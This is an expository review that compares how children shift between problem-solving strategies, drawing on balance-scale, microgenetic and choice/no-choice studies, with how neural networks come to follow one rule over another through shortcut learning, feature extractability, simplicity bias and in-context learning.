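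Jansen and van der Maas later tested people aged 5 to 19, and reported in *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) that some used rules consistently and others did not. According to Jansen and colleagues, children using Rule I kept to it from one part of the test to another, but those using Rule II sometimes switched back and forth between it and Rule III. Rule II users also took unexpectedly long over problems where the numbers of weights differed. Rule II compares only the weights on those problems, which should be quick, so the children had apparently noticed the distances too, although the distances did not yet affect their answers.

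Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, doubt that there are separate rules. They object that a method that assumes hidden groups will describe the data in terms of groups even if none exist. Part of the dispute is about an experiment in which Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children nine problems in a row with two weights on each side. The left weights stayed on peg 1, while the right weights moved out from peg 2 to peg 6 and back again. The researchers expected some Rule I users to notice distance as the gap grew, and to keep using it as the gap shrank past the point where they had first noticed it. This lag would suggest a sudden change of rule instead of a gradual increase in attention to distance.

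Only seven children showed the lag. Another 26 switched to the right answer and stayed with it, and 11 switched back at the same gap where they had first switched. In a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, nine children switched for good and none showed either of the other patterns. Schapiro and McClelland reproduced nearly all of these results with a network that stores no rules and learns by gradually changing its connection weights, although a few children changed more abruptly than the network did. Sudden changes in behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a learner has separate rules.

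Hofman and colleagues tested a specific alternative, which corresponds to a blend. A child adds up the two differences with personal weights:

θ = α · Δw + (1 − α) · Δd

Here Δw is the number of weights on the right minus the number on the left, Δd is the same difference for distance, and α is how much the child relies on the number of weights. The child answers "right" if θ is above a small threshold, "left" if it is below minus that threshold, and "balance" otherwise.

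A child with α = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.05 answers "left" when there are two weights on the left at peg 1 and one on the right at peg 3, because θ is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1. Rule II gives the same answer. If the single weight moves out to peg 4, θ becomes −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2 and the child answers "right", whereas a Rule II user would still answer "left". With α = 0.9, the blend matches Rule II on every problem of this kind on a scale with six pegs a side. The two differ only on a longer scale, for instance when the single weight is on peg 11. A tester with an ordinary scale could not tell a child with α = 0.9 from a Rule II user, and would have no basis for predicting their answers on the longer one.

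Hofman and colleagues reanalysed 779 sets of answers to the 2002 paper test and compared them with data from 808 children who played an online balance-scale game. The game had a 20-second limit, immediate feedback, and rewards for quick correct answers. On the paper test, groups with fixed rules fitted best, and 36% of the children ignored distance whenever it conflicted with the number of weights, compared with only 4% in the game. None of the groups in the game matched Siegler's rules closely, and children did better when the torques on the two sides differed more, as they would if they were comparing amounts.

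The game's players were also younger on average, and many had a lot of practice, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It is still a reason not to assume that a child will follow the same rule on a timed test as on an untimed one.

### Observing a change while it happens

Balance-scale tests usually give snapshots of children at different ages. To find out how a child gets from one strategy to another, researchers use the microgenetic method, which Siegler and Crowley set out in *The microgenetic method* (1991). The method requires researchers to observe each child throughout the period of change, to observe often relative to how fast the child is changing, and to analyse every trial to infer what produced the change.

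An example shows why the second and third requirements matter. If ten children each abandon counting overnight, but in ten different weeks, the share of children who count falls gradually from 100% to zero, even though no child changed gradually. Testing each child only at the start and end would miss any strategy they used only in between.

Siegler and Jenkins (1989) followed eight preschoolers through 30 practice sessions over 11 weeks. The children could already add by counting from one, but did not yet count up from the larger number. After each problem, the researchers asked how the child had worked it out. These answers, together with video recordings, let them identify the trial on which a child first counted up. As in the SCADS simulation, discovery did not depend on failure, since the children's old methods were giving correct answers at the time, and no child tried an invalid method.

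Eight children are enough to show that discovery can happen without failure, but not to estimate how often it does. Thirty sessions of addition are also a lot of practice, so the study may have caused some of the changes it recorded. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* concludes that changes under frequent testing appear comparable to those in longer studies, only faster. That supports using the method to learn the order in which changes happen, but not to predict when they will happen in a child outside the study. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid the effects of repeated testing by saving copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and testing those as often as they like without affecting the original.

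A single short series of problems can change which rule a child uses. Jansen and colleagues gave 420 children a balance-scale test before and after such a series, and analysed the results of 349. After a series in which the distances became steadily more noticeable, 46% of Rule I users had moved to Rule II, compared with 6% after a control series without feedback. Showing children the correct answers had no measurable effect on this shift.

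Children who already used Rule II responded differently to problems that set distance against weight. Most kept their rule if they got no feedback, but all of them abandoned it if they saw the beam tip. About 58% of these moved to Rule III, and the rest gave answers that fitted no known rule. Two weeks later, the changes had lasted only among children who had started with Rule I. The researchers assigned whole school classes to each condition, so some of these differences may come from the classes. But the results suggest that learning that a strategy is wrong can make a child's next strategy harder to predict, because the child doesn't also learn what to do instead.

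### Using a shortcut before reporting it

Asking children how they solved a problem works only if they know. Siegler and Stern (1998) tested this with shortcut problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. As Siegler describes the study, the researchers gave 39 German second graders a first test and followed the 31 who did not use the shortcut on it. In four of the study's eight weekly sessions, one group of children had 20 shortcut problems, while the other had a mix of 10 shortcut problems and 10 ordinary ones such as 18 + 5 − 7.

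The researchers recorded how long each child took to solve a problem and how the child explained the solution. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they had not calculated, the trial counted as use of the shortcut. If the child was just as quick but claimed to have added and subtracted, the trial counted as unconscious use of the shortcut. Trials of eight seconds or more counted as calculation if the child's behaviour and explanation agreed.

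Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported it. They averaged 12 seconds per trial on the three trials before the first unconscious use, and less than three seconds on that first use, so they had probably stopped doing the full calculation. Their being unaware of the shortcut is less certain, since a child might notice it and still say "I added them" because that is what schoolwork normally requires. This hardly matters for forecasting, because the new strategy can be detected from the solution time either way.

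Siegler and Araya's simulation, SCADS*, offers an explanation for the delay. In the program, a strategy becomes reportable when its number of uses multiplied by its average duration passes a threshold. A 12-second calculation scores 12 after one use, but a two-second shortcut needs six uses to reach the same score. In most runs, the program used the shortcut before it became reportable, though it skipped this stage more often than the children did.

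In the group that practised only on shortcut problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously, answering fast without reporting it, on 80% of the three trials before they first reported using it, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment. Fast but unreported answers are therefore a promising sign that a child is about to discover the shortcut. However, the 80% figure measures how often the sign appears just before a discovery, and a forecaster needs to know how often a discovery follows the sign. Nearly all the children eventually discovered the shortcut, so the sign is mostly useful for predicting when a child will discover it rather than whether.

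Once children in this group had reported the shortcut, they kept using it for the rest of the session. A week later, on each of the first four trials, fewer than 35% used it, but more than 90% were using it again by the end of that session. Predicting that children would do the same as last time would therefore have worked very well from one problem to the next, but poorly across the week between sessions.

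The unconscious shortcuts show that children's reports of their strategies can be wrong at the moment of change, when researchers most need them. This complicates Siegler's own view, for which he cites the work with Jenkins, that children from the age of five report their strategies accurately and that reporting does not alter what they do. *Microgenetic studies of self-explanation* (Siegler, 2009) discusses encouraging children to explain as a teaching method, so asking them about their strategies may also change what they do.

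### Overlapping waves

According to overlapping waves theory, as described in Siegler's chapter, each strategy becomes more common and then less common while others are doing the same. Traditional accounts describe development as a staircase, with a child thinking in one way for a long time and then stepping up to the next. A summary of one of Siegler's research grants, published by Grantome, lists the theory's main claims. People usually have several ways of thinking about a problem, and development both adds new ones and changes how often they use each. They choose adaptively from early on and get better at choosing, while their understanding of the subject limits which new strategies they come up with.

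The best test of the wave pattern is *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (van der Ven, Boom and colleagues, 2012), which followed more children than the studies of discovery did. It recorded the strategies and accuracy of 98 children once a week for eight weeks as they learned single-digit multiplication. A statistical model with overlapping waves fitted their choices of strategy. The maturity of children's strategies was closely related to their accuracy, both in where they started and in how fast they changed. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, predicted both maturity and accuracy.

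de Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, used the same kind of model on a different task. They showed 66 children, aged about 11, chains of interlocking gears and asked which way the last gear would turn. Some children traced the push from gear to gear with their eyes or hands. Others labelled the gears "left, right, left", skipped every other gear, or counted them, since the first and last gears turn in opposite directions when the number of gears is even. Children got 73% of problems right when tracing and 94% when counting.

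The model places each child on a single scale of skill and gives the probability of every strategy at each point. At one point, tracing and labelling are about equally likely, so even knowing a child's exact level would not reliably predict which of the two the child would use. The model also allows a child to slip back or skip a strategy. But the researchers chose the order of the strategies in advance, and they had to drop one of the ten measurements and make another adjustment before the model fitted acceptably. The fit makes their order plausible but does not rule out other orders.

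The children explained their method after every three problems, and some had difficulty with the fourth problem, which came right after they were first asked to explain. de Bordes and colleagues attribute this to insufficient practice beforehand, but the interruption could also have distracted them.

Together, these studies strongly support the claim that children keep using several strategies for weeks. The claim doesn't hold for every child on the balance-scale task, where many young children use only Rule I. Jansen and van der Maas therefore describe their account as a restricted form of overlapping waves, with both sudden and gradual transitions. The claim that children choose adaptively needs a different kind of evidence, because it depends on how well a child would have done with the strategies they didn't choose.

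### Choosing badly or executing badly

The children in the gear task chose their own methods, so the percentages can mislead. Counting may work better than tracing, or the children who counted might have done well with any method. The same problem can occur within one child. A child who remembers the easy sums and counts only on the hard ones will look bad at counting, even if counting is the better method for every hard sum.

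Siegler and Lemaire introduced the choice/no-choice method in 1997 to remove this bias. In one condition, people choose freely among the strategies. In the others, they have to use a single strategy on every problem, so the researcher can measure the speed and accuracy of each strategy on the same problems. The researcher can then compare a person's free choices with what would have worked best. The first study used the method to test predictions from ASCM about multiplication in younger and older adults.

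The following invented example has two children who each get half of a set of hard sums right when they choose freely.

| | Forced to count | Forced to remember | Free choice | Score with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% right | 30% right | Counts on one third of sums | 50% |
| Ben | 50% right | 30% right | Counts on every sum | 50% |

Ana counts well but often chooses the worse method. She gets 90% of problems right when she counts, but she counts on only one third of them and gets 30% of the rest right, so she scores 50% overall. Ben always counts, which is the better method, but makes mistakes in doing so. If a teacher told both to count every time, Ana's score should rise to 90% and Ben's would not change. Nobody could predict that from their free-choice scores. The multiplication study faced a similar difficulty, because working memory might affect which strategy a child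 picks, how well the child carries it out, or both.

*Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* reviews the first decade or so of this work. It is hard to make sure that people use the strategy they are assigned. An experimenter can see a child counting on their fingers but can't easily stop a child from counting silently when they are supposed to remember the answer. Practice in the forced conditions may also change how well the child performs or what the child chooses later. Choosing a strategy can itself take time and effort, which the forced conditions don't measure. For networks, ablation (disabling a component) is roughly equivalent to forcing a strategy, although a network with one strategy disabled may not use the other exactly as it did before.

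### What predicts the next strategy

Children who already vary their strategies seem more likely to learn. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, the psychologist Martha Alibali's team found that the children who learned best tended to express a variety of strategies, in both words and gestures. This correlation may arise because abler children both learn more and have more strategies to express. Variety is also a better predictor of whether a child is about to change strategies than of which strategy the child will change to.

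Gestures can be more specific. In a gesture-speech mismatch, a child expresses one idea in gesture and another in words. For example, a child might say that a beam will tip to the left "because there are more weights" while measuring the distances with two fingers. A tester who recorded only the words would classify the child under Rule I and miss the first sign of attention to distance. The long solution times of Rule II users and the fast answers in Siegler and Stern's study give similar clues.

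The gear task provides some evidence that gestures can predict a particular strategy. De Bordes and colleagues cite earlier work by Boncoddo and others, in which children who made more tracing gestures were more likely to later use the left-right labelling strategy. The proposed reason is that a hand tracing the gears moves one way and then the other, so the child acts out the alternation before putting it into words. These gestures are part of the child's current strategy, so this is not strictly a mismatch, but it suggests that the details of how a child carries out a strategy can help predict what will replace it.

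The evidence for problem features is stronger, because researchers can change the problems and see what happens. Making distance conspicuous moved nearly half of the Rule I users to Rule II within a few minutes. Siegler and Jenkins's preschoolers began to count up far more often when they were given sums like 24 + 3. But the conspicuous distances had no effect on children already using Rule II, so a forecaster needs to know both what is new about the problem and which strategy the child is using now.

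A new version of a task can also bring out strategies that older versions did not. Classic studies of putting objects in order suggested that children struggle to use systematic methods. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025) asked children to arrange animated bunnies from shortest to tallest while the bunnies' heights were hidden. Children found efficient methods without being taught.

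## Training experiments in which the data fit several rules

Researchers who train a network from scratch choose every example it learns from. They can therefore build training data on which two rules always give the same answers, train the network until it makes no mistakes, and then test it on diagnostic inputs where the rules disagree. Because the training data don't favour either rule, its answers to the diagnostic inputs show which one this kind of network tends to learn.

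Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or it could learn the rule of English grammar, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move the same word here, but they produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that always moves the first auxiliary scores 100% on sentences like those in training and 0% on sentences where the two rules give different questions.

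In real data, a shortcut usually fails on some of the training examples. Other experiments therefore vary how often the shortcut fails, or how easy the shortcut is to detect, and measure when the network stops relying on it.

### Same data, different outcomes

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. A useful shortcut on this task is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

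All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies varied this much even though about 10% of the training pairs with complete word overlap contradicted the shortcut, so the training data were not fully ambiguous.

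The copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the diagnostic test's six main categories of sentence pair, but their accuracy on the sixth ranged from 5% to 55%.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that copies that relied on word overlap and those that generalised better occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. A forecaster who can tell which region a copy is in can therefore roughly predict how it will treat the difficult pairs without testing it on any.

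Training runs that differ only in the order of their examples can generalise differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that started from identical weights and learned to judge whether two objects are the same. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most runs did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, but one or two did much worse on all of them. Each set-up had only five runs, which is too few to reliably estimate how common the bad outcome is.

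### Easy features and reliable features

BERT's internal representations contain the information needed to avoid the word-overlap shortcut, since a simple classifier can extract who did what to whom from them with over 90% accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* why a network would use a weak feature when a better one is available. They proposed that the choice depends on how easy each feature is to extract and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

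To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect one feature, giving it the data in successively larger blocks, and added up its prediction error, in bits, on each new block. The total is low for a feature that the classifier learns quickly.

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the correct rule was "contains a 1", which took about 290 bits, the network learned it perfectly with only 200 counterexamples to the shortcut among 200,000 training sequences. When the correct rule was "the first and last numbers are equal", which took about 398,000 bits, the network failed even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

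The researchers then made 20 small sets of artificial English sentences, each with a grammatical rule and a shortcut. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for another language model, T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract, models used it even without counterexamples in the data. Researchers can therefore use relative extractability to predict which feature a model will learn from fully ambiguous data, at least when they have already identified both candidates. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the choice.

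How easily a model can extract a feature depends on what it learned earlier. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on ambiguous sentences that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models favored the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a large amount of text. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples in a prompt. On two tasks, an early version of GPT-3 tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow meaning. A prediction about one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next. On a dataset of online comments, neither version had a clear preference.

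Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature and a less predictive shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

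In an image version of the experiment, the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the answer. The image classifier ResNet-18 relied on the colour of the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour was more reliable. This may help explain why classifiers fail to recognise cows on beaches, since the background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does.

Researchers can sometimes measure availability before any training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) suggests examining an untrained network to predict which features it will use, which takes little compute. Measuring early in training is less reliable when the data contain several shortcuts. In a dataset of birds photographed on land or water, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a second shortcut that the network at first learned more slowly than the correct labels. The availability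 measure gave this shortcut a low score and so failed to detect it.

### The examples that decide the rule

The data can also change which rule a network follows even when no example directly contradicts the other rule. Qin and colleagues mixed their ambiguous questions with a second task, repeating statements. Some statements had a centre-embedded clause, which comes between a subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In others, the clause came at the end.

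All the networks scored 100% on familiar questions. None of the 50 runs learned the grammatical rule for questions without centre-embedded statements to copy, but most runs did when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues explain that a network has to predict the next word in every sentence, and nearby words are a poor guide when clauses of varying length separate a subject from its verb. Tracking the sentence's structure works better, and the network then does the same for questions.

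Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome hard to predict. When 10% of the statements had the clause at the end, some runs learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on the diagnostic questions, while others learned the first-auxiliary rule and scored 0%. Many runs never settled on either rule, and their diagnostic accuracy rose and fell during training while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect.

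An average over runs can be misleading here. If 30 of 50 runs ended at 100% and 20 at 0%, the average of 60% would describe none of them. A forecaster should predict how likely each outcome is and check whether the particular run is stable. Qin and colleagues measure stability by saving a checkpoint every 2,000 training steps and averaging the changes in diagnostic accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. If accuracy keeps swinging during a run, a test result applies only to the checkpoint tested.

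The variety of the training sentences affects what networks learn, separately from the sentences' type. The researchers kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but changed how many distinct grammatical structures they contained. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks memorised the structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the grammatical rule. The same pattern appeared when the data favoured the first-auxiliary rule, so greater variety led networks to settle on a general rule, whether or not it was the right one.

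These networks had a vocabulary of only 72 words and were trained on only the two tasks, so the thresholds of 5 and 50 don't show where a large language model would become unstable. But the experiment gives a reason to inspect training examples beyond those that seem relevant, because the questions alone supported both rules equally well in every version of the data.

### Shortcuts for single digits

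Researchers can systematically list the many partial strategies for arithmetic. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider every rule that predicts one digit of a product from a few digits of the numbers being multiplied. To score a rule, they set the input digits it doesn't use to zero, multiply, and check how often the chosen digit of the result is correct.

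For 47 × 56 = 2,632, multiplying only the last digits gives 7 × 6 = 42, which ends in the correct digit, as it does for any two whole numbers. Rounding both numbers down to a multiple of ten gives 40 × 50 = 2,000, which starts with the correct digit, but the same rule fails on 93 × 47, where it gives 3,600 instead of 4,371. Neither rule gives the middle digits of 2,632, because these also depend on 40 × 6, 7 × 50 and the carries.

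The scores suggest that the first and last digits should be easy for models and the middle ones hard. Deng and colleagues trained two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to multiply numbers of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the answer and fell to about 10% in the middle, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Anyone can compute the scores before training, so they could be used to predict which digits will be harder.

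Deng and colleagues conclude that the models learn a series of increasingly complex shortcuts instead of the multiplication algorithm. Their results don't establish this, because the middle digits also require more steps in ordinary long multiplication, so a model that had partly learned the algorithm could make errors in the same places. Telling the two explanations apart would require multiplication problems on which a particular shortcut and a half-learned algorithm would produce different wrong digits.

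They also use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is, to estimate error rates. Doubling every product leaves the entropy unchanged, and accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. Asking only for the last digit cuts the entropy from 11.1 to 3.0 bits, and accuracy rose by 19 points for Gemma and 11 for Llama. But the last digit can also be predicted perfectly from just two input digits, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the lower entropy or the shortcut made the task easier.

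Models that write out their working allow a better comparison, between two methods that each took three steps. Standard multiplication had an average entropy of 7.8 bits per step and an accuracy of 86%, while repeated addition had 5.8 bits and 91%. Entropy predicted which method would produce fewer errors, but it can't predict which method a model would choose.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

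In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied a language model that writes out its reasoning, so they could observe its strategy directly, much as Siegler did with children. They gave the model an output and the code of the function that produced it, which turns one string of digits into another, and asked for several different inputs that produce that output.

One such function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, treating the first digit as the one after the last. A two-digit input gives "22" if its digits differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. Reasoning backwards from the output like this is called derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is guessing complete strings and checking each one.

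The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. Nearly all the reward depended on whether the answers were correct, and none depended on the strategy. In training, the strings had four to six digits and the model had to find two answers. The familiar test used new functions but kept these settings. Of the four out-of-distribution tests, one required three to six answers, one used outputs of six to ten digits, one combined both changes, and one used functions whose input and output have different lengths.

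A second language model classified each response as derivation or enumeration, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 responses. On familiar tasks, the trained model, which Pang and Wang call Mono, used derivation 85% of the time and got about 91% right. On the three harder OOD tests, it used derivation less than half the time. In most failures, it kept guessing strings until it reached the length limit. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the only change was a request for more answers, but fell to 6% on the functions that change the length.

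Pang and Wang then trained another copy, called Mixed, in which half of the training tasks used functions with exactly one valid input for each output. One such function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0. These tasks were less like the OOD tests, which always required several answers. Yet Mixed used derivation almost twice as often as Mono on OOD problems.

| | Mono | Mixed |
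|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar tasks | About 91% | About 91% |
| Derivation, length-changing functions | 48% | 92% |
| Accuracy, length-changing functions | 6% | 25% |

Both models did equally well on the familiar tasks, so their scores could not show the difference between them. The score counts correct answers regardless of how the model found them, and both models could find enough on short problems. Even someone who read Mono's reasoning on familiar tasks would have seen it derive the answer 85% of the time and probably expected it to keep doing so.

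Guessing succeeds more often when a problem has many correct answers. Of the 100 two-digit strings, 16 produce "22" under the difference function, but only one does under the reverse-and-add function. With six digits, a function like reverse-and-add has one correct string in a million. Training on tasks with a single answer therefore gives derivation a much larger advantage over guessing. Pang and Wang explain this in terms of information, since a step of derivation can rule out many candidates at once and a failed guess rules out only one. They also tested two other ways to make guessing less effective, a shorter length limit and extra restrictions on the digits, and both increased derivation.

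Greater variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, because adding more functions with several answers did not help. Two further runs of each model, with new seeds and newly sampled training data, gave similar results on the length-changing functions. Over the three runs, Mono averaged 5% accuracy on these functions and Mixed averaged 22%.

But the choice of strategy explains only part of the difference in accuracy. Mono scored 6% on the length-changing functions and used derivation on 48% of them, so its derivations were at most about 12.5% accurate. At that rate, using derivation on 92% of the problems would give a score of about 11%, while Mixed scored 25%. Unless the two models tried derivation on problems of different difficulty, Mixed must also have become better at derivation itself. As with Ana and Ben, knowing which strategy a model will choose isn't enough to predict its score.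 When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-answer tasks to three quarters, the model used derivation even more often, but its accuracy fell because it made more slips and sometimes gave too few answers.

They also tried to find out when the model settles on a strategy. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict whether a response would use derivation or enumeration. The strategy can often be predicted from the kind of problem alone. A probe trained on labels shuffled among problems with the same function and test set still reached 76%, where chance is 50%, so the real probe had to beat 76%.

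The probe did so for Mono before the model had written any reasoning, but for Mixed only after the model had written out its analysis of the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono starts OOD problems with its strategy already chosen, while Mixed takes more account of the problem. That is plausible, but the model has read the whole problem before it starts writing, so Mono's early signal could reflect something like the length of the requested output rather than a fixed habit. Mixed also rarely used enumeration, which leaves fewer examples for detecting an early signal. Either way, the probe might give a warning before Mono starts a long, fruitless search.

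The main results come from one base model, which the researchers chose because it could learn the task but did not master it immediately. Of the other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on familiar tasks after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps. The experiment shows that a good strategy can disappear outside the training range, but not how often this happens in other models.

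### Do networks prefer the simplest rule?

Many researchers explain results like these by saying that networks tend to learn simpler rules. To test this, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on knowing which rule the network learned. The standard theoretical measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out the rule. No general method can compute it, so researchers must estimate it.

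*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured some cues, such as colour, over others, such as orientation, and the order of preference closely matched the cues' estimated complexity. The study observed the preferences first and then explained them by complexity, so it does not test whether complexity can predict which cues networks will favour in a new case.

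Hermann and colleagues' results are a problem for any measure of simplicity based only on the rule. Multiplying a feature's signal by 64 can change which feature a network uses, even though a rule such as "answer yes if the feature is positive" stays exactly as simple. Pretraining can also make a grammatical rule easier to learn without making it shorter. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether one preference for simplicity holds across all learning tasks, and discusses the alternative that it holds only within particular domains.

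The best test of whether simplicity predicts which features a network will use relies on a measure of simplicity that depends on the learner. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark also helped predict the answer. To measure each feature's complexity, the researchers shuffled the other features so that only that one was informative, then measured how much data a network needed to learn it. This is essentially Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability.

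Their theory predicts that a network will use whichever feature gives the shortest total description of the training labels, counting both the rule and the corrections for its errors. Suppose the colour rule takes 500 bits to describe and needs 0.6 bits of correction per example, while the digit-shape rule takes 2,500 bits and needs 0.4. The theory then predicts that the network will use colour when trained on fewer than 10,000 examples and digit shape when trained on more.

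Across versions of the task, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory also correctly predicted that more data can make a network less reliable. When the watermarks were highly predictive but numerous, networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples to learn them.

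Simplicity can predict which rule a network will follow, if "simple" means easy for that kind of network to learn from those inputs. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the forecaster has already watched similar networks learn each feature separately. The method also requires a list of features that someone can isolate and shuffle, which was easy for coloured digits but would be much harder for the cues in a dangerous request. The theory predicts a sudden switch from one feature to another, but the real networks changed gradually and used both features near the crossover.

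## How the mixture changes during training

The networks that Marty and colleagues trained used different features depending on how much data they had. A single network can also change strategy partway through training, so a forecast that is right for one version of a model may be wrong after another week of training. Researchers track these changes by saving checkpoints and testing each one on the same diagnostic inputs.

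Checkpoints also allow experiments that are impossible in microgenetic studies of children. Researchers can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training on different data, or build a hybrid from the early version of one layer and the late version of another. Researchers have used the Pythia language models' public checkpoints to track the growth of arithmetic heuristics over training.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows three sizes of small transformer over a million training steps on an artificial language of six-symbol strings. It compares the models' scores on strings from the training data with their scores on grammatical strings they had not seen. Early in training, the two scores moved together in all three models. They later separated in the larger models, which gave more and more probability to the particular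 combinations they had seen. Testing only early checkpoints would therefore have suggested that all three models would keep treating new strings like familiar ones.

### Two ways to learn from a prompt

Most research on this question concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations will translate the next English word. It might recognise a task from training or work out a new one from the examples alone.

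*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies these two strategies in several simple settings. In one, a transformer is given a sequence of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. All its training sequences come from a fixed set of urns. The memorising strategy is to treat the balls as coming from one of those urns, calculate how likely each urn is, and average the urns' colour proportions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising strategy is to treat any mixture of colours as possible, count the balls of each colour in the prompt, add one to each count, and predict each colour with probability proportional to the result.

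Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the rest in each were blue.

| Balls in the prompt | Memorising: probability of red | Generalising: probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 8 red, 2 blue | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the first prompt comes from the 80% urn, memorising gives exactly the right answer and generalising is slightly off. If the other two come from a new urn with 60% red balls, generalising is much closer. A longer prompt from the new urn doesn't help memorising, which only assigns more probability to the 80% urn.

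Networks trained on a moderate number of tasks often generalise first and memorise later. Aaditya Singh and others drew attention to this pattern, called transient generalisation, in 2023. It is surprising that the networks learn to generalise at all, because training uses only familiar urns, where memorising does better.

### Four algorithms in one network

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly richer task, in which two-layer transformers learned to continue sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table giving the probability that each symbol follows each other symbol. The training data came from between 4 and 2,048 such chains.

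A network can retrieve a chain from training or infer a new one from the prompt. It can do either using the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs, which gives four possible algorithms. Two tests distinguish them. The first is to shuffle the prompt, which destroys the information about pairs but leaves the single-symbol counts unchanged, so it should affect only networks that use pairs. The second is to give each network a sequence from a new chain and check whether its predictions are closer to the training chains than to a fresh set of random chains. If they are, the network is retrieving.

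Park and colleagues then described each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. With 64 training chains, the network first relied on counts of single symbols in the prompt, then on counts of symbol pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly began to retrieve training chains instead.

The researchers fitted the weights using familiar chains only, then used them to predict how well each checkpoint would do on new chains. The predictions followed the rise and later decline in performance on new chains. In one run with 128 chains, performance on new sequences changed suddenly while the error on familiar ones changed smoothly, so the sudden change was visible in the weights but not in the training curve.

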